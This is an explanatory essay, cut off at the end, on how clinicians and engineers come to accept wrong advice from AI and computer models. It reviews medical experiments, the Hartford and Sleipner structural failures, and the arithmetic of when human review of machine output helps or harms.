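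In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The suggested diagnosis was accurate for six X-rays and inaccurate for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both the radiologists and the other physicians did much worse with inaccurate advice, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they believed it came from an AI, yet they followed it just as much.

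Physicians varied a great deal in how they responded to inaccurate advice. Among the internal and emergency physicians, 42% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received such advice, and 17% rejected it both times. Among radiologists, both figures were about 28%. Each physician received inaccurate advice only twice, so these groupings are rough, but a hospital cannot assume that its physicians will all respond alike. No trait the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be misled.

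This is good evidence for Zwaan and her co-authors' point, but the source of advice can matter, even if it did not matter for the wrong advice that Gaube and colleagues tested. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* used the same materials but gave only correct advice, and found that physicians were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI.

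The objection is less reassuring than it might appear. As Gaube and colleagues point out, a physician usually looks at a case herself before asking a colleague, whereas software can give her an answer before she has formed a view. She also consults colleagues about only a few patients, while software may advise her on all of them. Even if she is equally likely to follow a wrong answer from either source, she could act on more wrong answers overall.

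### When the advice is a treatment

It is harder to tell when a physician has chosen the wrong drug or dose than when one has misread an X-ray, because an X-ray usually has a right reading, while several drugs or doses are often defensible.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked five specialists to rate 24 antidepressants for each of five invented patients. The best choice scored 1 point, a fair one 0.5 and the worst 0. They then gave 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, 17 scenarios based on these patients. Five scenarios had no recommendation, and the other 12 had one that appeared to come from a machine-learning model. A third of those recommendations were bad, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs.

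The clinicians averaged 0.357 with no recommendation, 0.384 with a good one and 0.299 with a bad one. The drop after bad advice was small but statistically significant, while the gain after good advice was not significant. Someone who always followed the recommendations would have scored 0.667. The clinicians thus ignored most of the good advice, but the bad advice still lowered their scores. They were about as confident after bad advice as before.

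Explanations did not help the clinicians. When the software listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to a bad recommendation, the average fell to 0.262, the lowest in the experiment. This was probably because the facts were true and relevant to the patient, which made the recommendation look well founded.

Scepticism did not make clinicians more accurate either. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity, but accuracy fell slightly as familiarity rose. People who reject nearly all advice avoid the bad recommendations but also miss the good ones.

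Even specialists don't know the best doses for treating sepsis. Intensive care doctors must decide how much fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe both for 16 patients each. AI advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour, compared with what doctors prescribed for the same patients without advice. Seeing what other doctors had prescribed shifted it by 70 ml per hour, which was not statistically significant. The comparison is not quite fair, because the other doctors' doses were real ones and differed in size from the AI's. The shifts measure how much doctors were influenced, but we can't tell whether the changes would have harmed patients, because the right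 doses are unknown.

Members of the same group then ran an experiment in which some of the AI's advice was plainly dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor did an examination, chose doses, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise the doses. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. Two of the six recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

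The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The 92% in the paper's summary also includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the plan, on the assumption that the senior doctor would have stopped it. A scripted attempt by the nurse to change the doctors' minds worked 5% of the time.

This is much better than the mammography results, and the study's design explains much of the difference. The doctors had committed to a dose before they saw the advice, had no time limit, and knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients. The errors were also easy to recognise. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that other doctors who tried out the cases agreed with the safe and unsafe ratings 93% of the time. The participants also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so some of the 83% may reflect a general reluctance to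 let a machine give drugs by itself.

Festor and colleagues also measured how far the advice moved each doctor's own prescription:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

A doctor who first chooses 100 ml per hour, sees advice of 500 and settles on 200 has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, which gives an influence score of 0.25. The score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor may therefore refuse a dangerous plan and still move her own dose towards it.

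The most encouraging result comes from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used an AI system whose recommendations improved on doctors' actual decisions across 6,928 sepsis patients but were much weaker in complex cases. They gave 228 US critical care physicians six of those complex decisions. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed it. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time. The researchers think that a doubtful recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case. Doing better than always following the advice is not hard when the advice is usually poor, but the result does show specialists correcting a plan instead of simply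 accepting or rejecting it.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn from results when a system keeps being wrong. They gave 105 physicians 60 patients each with an imaginary disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups.

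The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 patients in the first group would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 in the other group. After all 60 patients, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the other, when the correct answer for both was 50. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and they did not notice.

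The physicians had no other information about these patients, so believing the labels was sensible at first. But acting on a label changes the evidence. A physician who gives the drug mostly to patients labelled sensitive sees most of her treated recoveries in that group, which seems to confirm the label. To discover the mistake, she has to compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients within each group, which few people do in their heads.

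### What specialists wrote in two working hospitals

All these experiments planted errors in artificial cases. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of copying among 111 specialists treating real patients at two hospitals in western China. Their chatbot, PreA, interviewed patients before the appointment and wrote a report with a history, possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatments. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it.

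If specialists were adopting the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have looked different when they had read a report. Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish notes written after reading a report from notes written without one. It did little better than guessing, with an F1 score of 0.57 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1). They also found no significant differences when they compared history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately. They call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption.

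This evidence comes from ordinary clinics with consultations of three or four minutes, where one might expect copying. But the trial made copying difficult. The researchers had specialists read PreA's report on the patient's phone so that they could not paste it into their notes, and the specialists spent about 15 seconds on it. The separate comparisons for diagnoses, tests and treatments counted how many the specialist had recorded, so they could not detect when a specialist replaced one diagnosis with another. Roughly a quarter to a third of the notes were also blank in the areas that the researchers compared with PreA's reports.

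No one planted errors in PreA's reports, either. Where specialists had written something, they rarely disagreed with PreA. It may have been usually right, they may have deferred to it, or both. The trial's results make wholesale copying unlikely under these conditions, but they don't show what the specialists would have done with a wrong report. Of the 111 specialists, 72 said PreA was useful for decisions, and 63 of those 72 valued its diagnostic suggestions.

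### What makes wrong advice easier to accept

Researchers have studied inexperience more than any other condition, and the results are less consistent than the mammography study suggests. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a literature review, includes 11 studies of how expertise affects what clinicians do with AI advice. In four, experts followed the advice less often than novices did, and in the other seven there was no clear relationship. Nagendran and colleagues found no association between experience and how closely doctors followed the AI's doses. Junior doctors in the simulated ward stopped slightly fewer unsafe plans than senior doctors, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but they asked for a second opinion far more often (70% against 28%). Experience probably helps most with tasks that experts can do quickly and well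 unaided, such as recognising a harmless kink in an artery.

A run of correct advice also seems to matter, though none of these experiments varied it directly. Dratsch and colleagues opened with ten correct suggestions and found a large effect. Jacobs and colleagues found a small one after telling clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, so that they would not come to trust any one model. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the run of correct advice caused the difference. But someone who sees ten correct answers in a row, and knows nothing else about the system, might reasonably put the chance that the next is wrong at about 1 in 12. In the Dratsch study, nearly 1 in 3 of the later suggestions were wrong. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that the same thing could happen in practice, when an update to the mammography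 machine or the AI changes a system that radiologists have learned to rely on.

The evidence on time pressure is also indirect. The doctors in the simulated ward had unlimited time and rejected most dangerous plans, but the design gave them other advantages too. Time should matter because a clinician can accept a plan in a second but may need several minutes to check it. No experiment described here tested this directly by giving physicians the same wrong advice but different amounts of time.

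The effort of verifying a plan may explain more than any of these. Sánchez proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps clinicians most when they can check its output with little effort. A radiologist can inspect a marked region of a mammogram in seconds, and the NHS readers dismissed many false marks. She can check the unmarked regions only by searching the whole image as if she had no AI, and the same readers missed cancers in those regions. She has to redo most of the reasoning to check a diagnosis.

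Results on explanations fit this idea reasonably well. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, most of them with answers from GPT-4 in one of three formats. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis or one with step-by-step reasoning ended up agreeing with it in roughly 25% to 31% of cases. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, agreed with the wrong top choice in 63% to 80%. A radiologist given a list has five claims to assess and may settle for the one at the top, whereas step-by-step reasoning lets her look for the step that fails.

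Even that works only if the clinician goes back to the evidence. Eye-tracking in the simulated ward showed that doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but no more at the monitor or the patient's chart to find out what was wrong. They didn't need to, since the doses were extreme. A physician would have to go back to the patient to catch a wrong dose that looks ordinary, like the one for the woman with the clot.

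## How engineers come to trust a wrong design

An engineer can often get evidence that a physician lacks, because she can measure a structure during construction. If it bends far more than the plan predicts, something in the plan is wrong. In two well-documented failures, engineers had such evidence, or could have produced it in a few minutes, and trusted the computer anyway. Both cases involved conventional software, decades before today's AI. The programs calculated what the engineers asked them to, but the engineers had described the structures incorrectly.

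### The roof of the Hartford Civic Center

Early on 18 January 1978, the roof of a sports arena in Hartford, Connecticut, fell 25 metres to the floor under heavy snow. The arena was empty, but about 5,000 people had watched a basketball game there a few hours before. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of steel bars, measuring 91 by 110 metres and resting on four pylons. Martin and Delatte (2001) explain in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* that the engineers chose an unusual layout to save money and relied on state-of-the-art computer analysis to confirm that it was safe.

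The roof failed by buckling. A short, thick bar under compression fails when the steel crushes, but a long, thin one bows sideways and gives way at a much lower load. For an ideal bar, the buckling load is

P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, I measures how well the shape of the bar's cross-section resists bending, and L is the length between the points where something stops the bar from moving sideways. Because L is squared, a bar with a brace at its middle can carry four times as much as the same bar without one.

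The bars in the top layer of Hartford's roof were 9.14 metres long, and the engineers counted on braces at their midpoints. As built, the bars along the edges had no effective midpoint brace, partly because the diagonal members joined the frame some distance below them. The missing support alone cut a bar's capacity by 75%, according to *Hartford Civic Center Arena Roof Collapse* (Martin, 1999). Other details cut it further. The original design allowed a force of 160,000 pounds at the connections typical of the east and west edges, but as built they could safely take only 15,440.

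The computer model could not show this because it left out the braces, which the engineers had assumed would work. It included only the top and bottom bars and the main diagonals. The engineers had also applied the roof's weight only at the main joints, although some posts pressed down on the midpoints of bars. Lev Zetlin Associates, the firm that investigated the collapse for the city, concluded that a fuller model would have shown the designer the instability.

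While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors reported excessive sagging at some joints. After it was jacked into place, its measured deflection was twice what the computer had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected. According to Tara Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, they also pointed to the simplifying assumptions in the computer's calculations. The frame had sagged so much that the supports for the outside panels did not fit. The project manager told the subcontractor to deal with the problem or be responsible for delays, so the subcontractor trimmed some supports and remade others. A year after the roof was finished, a member of the public complained that it was visibly sagging, and the engineers reassured the city again.

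A rough calculation shows what was wrong with the engineers' explanation. In a simple model, a frame's deflection is proportional to load divided by stiffness. Before the roof deck went on, the main load was the frame's own weight. The engineers had estimated this at 18 pounds per square foot, but it was 23. If they based their prediction on that estimate, the error would make the deflection 23/18 = 1.28 times as large as predicted. To reach twice the prediction, the frame must also have had only 1.28/2 = 64% of the stiffness in the model. The engineers may have been right that the model's simplifications explained the discrepancy, but they were relying on the same model as evidence that the roof was safe.

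On the night of the collapse, the roof was carrying 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, about half the 140 it should have been able to bear. The most overloaded bars buckled, and their neighbours took on the extra load and buckled too. A second firm of investigators thought the first bars had twisted instead of bowing sideways, but agreed that gross design errors were to blame and that the roof had begun to fail on the day it was completed. Other safeguards were missing. The construction manager refused to hire a structural engineer to inspect the work, and the city did not require the outside review it usually demanded for a project of this size.

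### The Sleipner platform

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea, with a concrete base 110 metres high. On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck when a wall cracked and water rushed in. The 22 people on board escaped, and the base sank within 18 minutes. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the total loss at about $700 million.

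The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. The small triangular gaps between them, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with seawater. The water pressed on the tricell walls, so the designers needed to know the shear at the ends of each wall, which is the force that tends to make the wall slide past its support.

Sleipner's engineers used finite element analysis, in which they divided the structure into small blocks called elements and a program calculated the forces in each. The model had 23,000 elements, but only four along each tricell wall. In the area that failed, the analysis gave shear forces that were only 53% of the correct values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). Statoil, the Norwegian state oil company, had ordered the platform.

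NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from an association for engineering simulation, explains how a poor mesh of elements can cause an error this large. Shear in such a wall is zero at the middle and rises steadily to a maximum at the ends. The program calculates stress at points inside each element, so an engineer has to work out the value at the end of the wall from points further in. This can work well with rectangular elements, because the stress at the centre of the element happens to equal the average shear across the wall at that point. That is not true of skewed elements like those in the Sleipner mesh. When NAFEMS tested a similar mesh on a simplified wall, the shear at the centre of the element was wrong by about 48%. An engineer who took the shear calculated there as the maximum for the wall would have been wrong by about 62%.

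The designers then used a second program to decide where the concrete needed steel. Because the calculated shear was low, the design included no stirrups, the steel bars that tie a wall together through its thickness, at the level where the wall failed. They stopped just below it. A steel bar about a metre long also crossed each corner of the tricell, but it was too short to make up for the missing stirrups. The wall failed under the pressure of about 65 metres of water. It was supposed to withstand 70 metres with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should not have failed below 105 metres. Collins and colleagues calculated that it could have resisted about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued upwards or the corner bars had been half a metre longer.

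The engineers made some manual checks, but only at locations the software had identified as critical. These did not include the ends of the tricell walls, because one program had underestimated the force there and the other had overestimated the strength. The engineers made an error of omission, as did the NHS mammogram readers who missed cancers in places the AI had not marked.

### A check that fits on the back of an envelope

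An engineer could have found the error in the shear force without a computer. Take a strip of tricell wall one metre high that spans 5 metres between its supports, the span implied by the simplified geometry that NAFEMS used. The water pushes evenly along the strip with pressure p. By symmetry each end carries half the total, so the shear at each end is

V = pL / 2 = 2.5p

where L is now the span of the wall. Water pressure rises by about 10 kilonewtons per square metre for every metre of depth, so at 65 metres p is about 650. The total push on the strip is 650 × 5 = 3,250 kilonewtons, and each end must carry 1,625, roughly the weight of 165 tonnes.

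An analysis that found only 53% of the correct shear would put about 860 kilonewtons at each end. The two ends together would then resist 1,720 of the 3,250 kilonewtons, with nothing to resist the rest. The engineer can see that this is impossible without knowing anything about the mesh, or even about concrete.

The check alone would not have produced a safe wall. Statoil's investigators found that the joint needed its own detailed analysis even if the forces had been right. The building code's formulas also overestimated the wall's strength, predicting failure at 120 metres of water when the wall failed at 65. An engineer who put the correct force into those formulas might therefore still have approved the wall. But she would have known that the analysis behind the whole platform was wrong by nearly half in at least one place, which is a good reason to stop and find out why.

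### Whether the engineers could have known

In *Resonating Cultures*, Ger Wackers (2004) argues that the design mistake was easy to see only after the platform had sunk, and that the designers were doing their job as well as they could. He disagrees with a Norwegian professor of marine engineering, who told him that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen the mistake. Wackers interviewed the designers and read their companies' internal reports.

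He describes a series of choices that each looked sensible. The team made the walls thinner than on earlier platforms because extra concrete seemed wasteful with such an accurate design tool. The tricell walls then turned out to be too long for their thickness, so the team shortened them by filling the sharp corners with concrete. Colleagues thought this was smart, but it also reduced the number of elements along each wall from six to four. Someone proposed a minimum amount of steel at every level, regardless of the analysis. The engineers rejected this because of the cost and weight, because the walls were already crowded with steel, and because they trusted the results.

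The firm responsible for the detailed engineering also questioned the mesh's skewed elements in October 1988, and an outside verifier was concerned about irregular ones. Two consultants then reviewed every case and proposed corrections to several. The team did not change the tricell elements because their angles were off by 13 and 26 degrees and, according to a handbook, results were generally good up to 45 degrees.

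On this account, the designers do not seem to have been careless. They tested the mesh against a handbook and past projects, but they did not test the answer against a separate calculation. They had reason at the time to choose the tricells for such a check. Wackers reports that tricell corners had cracked during the construction of an earlier platform, Statfjord A, in the 1970s. The later Gullfaks platforms had closed tricells, so crews could reduce the water pressure inside them. Sleipner's open tricells removed that protection, which made the corners a natural place for a five-minute hand calculation.

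After the accident, the engineers could not wait for corrected software, because the lost gas production was worth perhaps $1 million a day. They designed the replacement with the slide-rule methods of 20 years earlier, which was possible only because people still knew them. They had built most of it before the new computer results arrived.

The Norwegian research institute SINTEF, which advised Statoil's investigators, called for more teaching of basic structural mechanics and for commercial programs to warn users automatically about likely errors (Ivar, 1997, *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*). Such warnings would catch some bad meshes, but a warning based on the handbook's 45-degree limit would not have flagged Sleipner's mesh.

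### Why optimization finds a model's errors

At both Hartford and Sleipner, engineers saved material or money because a computer model indicated it was safe. The engineering writer Henry Petroski, whom Martin and Delatte quote, observed that designers who worked by hand could not refine every part and usually settled for heavier structures than they needed. The extra material protected against errors they did not know about. With a computer, they could trim each part to the minimum the model allowed, which left less protection against errors in the model. Sleipner's designers specified some outer walls at 490 millimetres instead of 500, which Collins and colleagues take as a sign of how precise the designers thought their methods were. But the true shear in the failed area was 1.89 times the calculated value (1/0.53), far more than a safety factor of 1.5 can cover.

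Optimization also makes errors worse by selecting for them, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Suppose 100 possible designs are equally strong, and a model estimates the strength of each with a random error whose standard deviation is 10%. The estimates are right on average, but the design with the highest estimate will typically look about 25% stronger than it is, because it is the one the model overestimated most. With 1,000 designs, the overestimate is typically about 32%, and with a million it is nearly 50%.

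Real cases are less extreme because similar designs tend to share the same errors, and because designs differ in their true strength, so a wide search finds some that really are better. But the bias still runs in the same direction, and the more designs a program tries, the less its user should trust the model's estimate for the winning design. Engineers in the 1970s and 1980s compared a modest number of alternatives, whereas a program that generates designs by itself can compare millions.

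### Design teams with an AI assistant

At Hartford and Sleipner, the computer analysed the design but did not propose it. A group of researchers centred on Carnegie Mellon University has run experiments on whether engineers do better or worse when the computer does both. Many of these experiments used trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars like those in many bridges. The group first built an AI that designed trusses better than people did. They then gave it to human teams as an assistant and abruptly changed the problem in the middle of the task.

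Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) found in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* that the AI helped weak teams until the problem changed, but hurt strong teams throughout. The change of problem therefore cannot fully explain the harm, because strong teams were already doing worse when the AI was working on a familiar kind of problem.

In *Focus and Modality*, a review of the group's work, McComb, Boatwright and Cagan (2023) write that the better designers became "lethargic" and relied too much on the AI and too little on their own insights. Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI reduced the mental demand on designers in strong teams and gave them an "illusion of success". A short summary on Carnegie Mellon University's website, *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, gives "cognitive overload" as the cause instead, but this is hard to reconcile with lower mental demand,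 and the paper is more reliable. If the designers believed they were doing well, they had no reason to go back to their own way of working.

It is still odd that an assistant that could outperform people made good designers worse, and the experiment did not establish why. One possible reason is that a truss takes shape over many steps, so a move that suits the AI's own sequence may spoil a design that a person is developing in a different direction.

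Later experiments by members of the group were more encouraging. *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022) reports that teams with AI coordinated, communicated and performed better, adapted better to disruptions, and explored a wider range of solutions. The AI took over part of the work, so that people could "think more and act less".

*Adaptation Through Communication* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports another experiment, in which researchers replaced two members of each five-person team with AI agents and changed the market conditions halfway through, giving the agents a problem they had not been trained for. After the change, the mixed teams had more trouble coordinating but performed about as well as all-human teams, which is a good result with three people instead of five. McComb and colleagues also describe a study in which teams designed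 a fleet of delivery drones and planned its operations. An AI followed each team's messages and design changes and suggested how its members could work together better. It did this as well as human managers.

The results may differ because of how the work was divided between people and AI. The truss AI could do the designers' whole job, so they could stop thinking about the problem and still have something to submit. In the later studies, the AI did part of the job or commented on how the team was working, and people still had to decide which problem to solve. The 2022 paper attributes its gains to "appropriately interfaced" AIs, which fits this explanation, but the studies used different tasks and AIs, so they cannot confirm it.

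Such experiments are also limited as evidence about Hartford or Sleipner because nobody builds the designs. In the drone work, a simulation calculates the team's profit, and in the truss work, the usual measure is a calculated ratio of strength to weight. If the simulation had left out a mode of failure, as Hartford's model did, a team that exploited the gap would have received a high score. The experiments measure how well people design within a model, not whether they notice when the model is wrong.

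The group has also studied how individual designers decide whether to trust an AI's suggestion. In *Are confident designers good teammates to artificial intelligence*, 100 mechanical engineering students each worked through 30 trusses with an AI teammate, trying to make the change that would most improve each truss's strength-to-weight ratio. People often misjudge the AI's ability or their own, which leads to bad designs, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*. The university's summary describes a vicious cycle in which designers blame themselves for the AI's poor performance, lose confidence, and then rely even more on its bad advice. An engineer in that state would find it hard to act on a measurement that contradicted the AI's advice.

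### Designs that nobody can explain

Engineers at Hartford and Sleipner could at least say what each part of their structure was for, which is not possible with some machine-generated designs. A group at Princeton University led by the electrical engineer Kaushik Sengupta has used AI to create parts of wireless chips through inverse design. Normally, an engineer starts from a shape she understands, such as a coil or a strip of a certain length, calculates what it does to a signal, and adjusts it. In inverse design, she specifies the effect she wants, and a program searches for a shape that produces it. The Princeton group trained a neural network to predict how a pattern of metal would affect radio signals. This is much faster than a full simulation, so the program can try a vast number of patterns. The patterns it chose look random, and some performed better than conventional designs.

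Sengupta said of these structures that "humans cannot really understand them". The ordinary equations of electromagnetism apply, and a full simulation can predict what a pattern will do, but there is no account of what each part does. In a conventional filter, an engineer can say that a strip blocks a certain frequency because of its length, and that a longer strip would block a lower one. With a pattern that looks random, she cannot say which patch of metal matters, or what will happen if the factory leaves an edge slightly rounded, unless she simulates or measures it again.

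Measurement can still establish that a chip works. An engineer sends in signals of known frequency and strength and records how much comes out. If 300 chips from a production line all pass, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the line's chips would fail the same test, because if 1% were faulty, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be just under 5%. She can conclude this without understanding why the chip's pattern works. But the conclusion applies only to the frequencies, temperatures and manufacturing process she tested. If she understood the design, she could also reason about conditions a little beyond those.

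Measurement also protects against the optimizer's curse. The search favours patterns whose performance the neural network overestimates, so an engineer should expect the winning pattern to perform somewhat worse than predicted. She can find out how much worse by running a full simulation of that one pattern, then making the chip and testing it.

This approach suits chips because they are small and cheap enough to test in large numbers. It suits a platform or an arena roof much less well, because there is only one of each and engineers can't test it to destruction first. Engineers tested full-scale sections of Sleipner's walls only after the real ones had failed. For one-off structures, they have to rely more on understanding the design, measuring the structure during construction, and using checks that do not depend on the model that produced the design.

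Some of those checks work even on designs that nobody understands. The ends of Sleipner's wall had to carry the full force of the water pressing on it, however complicated the mesh was. Patterned metal with no power supply cannot give out more power than it receives, so a prediction that it does must be wrong. Such checks can rule out some bad designs in minutes, but they cannot prove that a design is good.

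Language models raise a different difficulty, because they can produce a wrong design that looks conventional. Suppose an engineer asks one to size a steel column 6 metres tall and does not mention whether anything braces it halfway up. If the model assumes a brace that does not exist, it will use 3 metres for L in the buckling formula and overestimate the column's buckling load by a factor of four. The formula and the arithmetic will be correct, and so may the rest of the report. A conventional program usually requires the engineer to enter the unbraced length herself, so she has to think about bracing at least briefly. When a language model fills in the length, she has to remember to check it, and an engineer early in her career may not know to do so. She can check it by looking on the drawings for the beam that is supposed to hold the column in place.

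## When a human check helps and when it does harm

Checking whether the drawings show the beam that braces a column takes a minute and can hardly make the design worse. Many other checks can do harm, because a professional who can reject wrong plans will also reject some right ones. Whether her review helps depends on how often she rejects wrong plans, how often she rejects right ones, and how often the machine is wrong.

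### The arithmetic of an override

Let p be the machine's error rate, h the chance that the professional catches and corrects an error, and f the chance that she wrongly overturns a correct plan. On average, her review removes p·h errors per case and adds (1 − p)·f. If all errors do equal harm, review helps only if

p·h > (1 − p)·f

Suppose a physician corrects 60% of the wrong plans she sees and spoils 5% of the right ones. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, then among 100 patients she removes 6 errors and adds 4.5, which is a small improvement. Now suppose a new version of the tool is wrong in only 1%. She removes 0.6 errors and adds 4.95, so the error rate rises from 1% to 5.35%, although she is as skilled and careful as before. To break even, she would have to spoil only about 0.6% of the right plans, or one in 165.

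Rejecting a wrong plan counts towards h only if the replacement is right. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses and only 6% to 9% of its right ones. They were still less accurate than GPT-4 alone, which was right in 80% of the cases. At those rates, they replaced at most 7.4 right diagnoses per 100 cases with wrong ones, and their lower accuracy means they corrected fewer than they replaced. Since GPT-4 was wrong in 20 cases per 100, they corrected at most 37% of its wrong diagnoses, about half the share they rejected.

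Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Let M be the average harm from a machine error that the physician corrects, and O the average harm from a wrong override. Review then helps if

p·h·M > (1 − p)·f·O

With a 1% error rate and the same h and f, M has to be more than 8.25 times O. A rare catastrophe can easily meet that condition. Suppose an anticoagulant dosing tool makes a fatal error once in 10,000 patients, and the physician usually orders another blood test when she doubts a dose. For every 10,000 patients, she prevents 0.6 deaths and orders about 500 needless tests, or about 830 per death prevented. Most people would accept that. If she instead withheld the drug whenever she had doubts, the review would be indefensible, because about 500 patients would go without treatment for their clots.

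A hospital can also choose which plans to review. In the clinic described earlier, the tool is wrong in 2% of cases inside its limits of validity and 40% of cases outside them, and 5% of patients fall outside. If the physician reviews all 100 plans, she removes 2.3 errors and adds 4.8. If she reviews only the five plans for patients outside the limits, she removes 1.2 errors and adds 0.15, so her review does more good than harm. This works only if somebody can tell her which five patients to look at. The complex sepsis cases that Sivaraman and colleagues studied were good candidates for review because the AI's advice was usually not optimal.

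### Why people catch fewer errors when errors are rare

The example kept h at 60% when the error rate fell from 10% to 1%, but in practice h probably falls too. The physician corrects an error in about one plan out of 17 at the higher error rate and one in 167 at the lower, yet each check takes the same effort. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that people who monitor a rarely failing system get worse at it over time. They also describe a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

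Some of this deference is reasonable. When the tool is wrong 10% of the time, 6 of the physician's 10.5 changes per 100 patients are improvements. When it is wrong 1% of the time, only about one change in nine is an improvement. A physician who discovered this would be right to override less often. But unless she could tell which of her doubts were sound, she would lower h, her chance of correcting a wrong plan, along with f, her chance of spoiling a right one. Whether her changes help overall depends on the ratio of h to f. With a 1% error rate, h has to be 99 times f for her to break even, and in the example it is 12 times f.

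The errors that remain in a good tool are probably also harder to spot, since developers will have fixed the obvious ones. A physician may also make the same mistake as the machine without seeing its suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestions were wrong, doctors who could not see them made the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. An independent check would therefore have missed more than a third of these errors.

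When the doctors could see the wrong suggestions, they agreed with them 55.8% of the time, though that increase could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant helped. The doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the doctors without AI could not look anything up. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

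### What happens when people and AI work together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and people using AI. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

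People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were stronger (g = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. To raise the AI's score from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors per 100 pictures, so h was at least 63%.

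Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this, but it fits the override formula, since someone who knows birds well will have a higher h and a lower f. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the averages come mostly from the same arrangement as a physician reviewing a plan.

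Most of those experiments used older and simpler AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update covering only generative AI, found much the same pattern in 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the update, and the human checks on their work were small. The results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic.

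### Physicians with a language model

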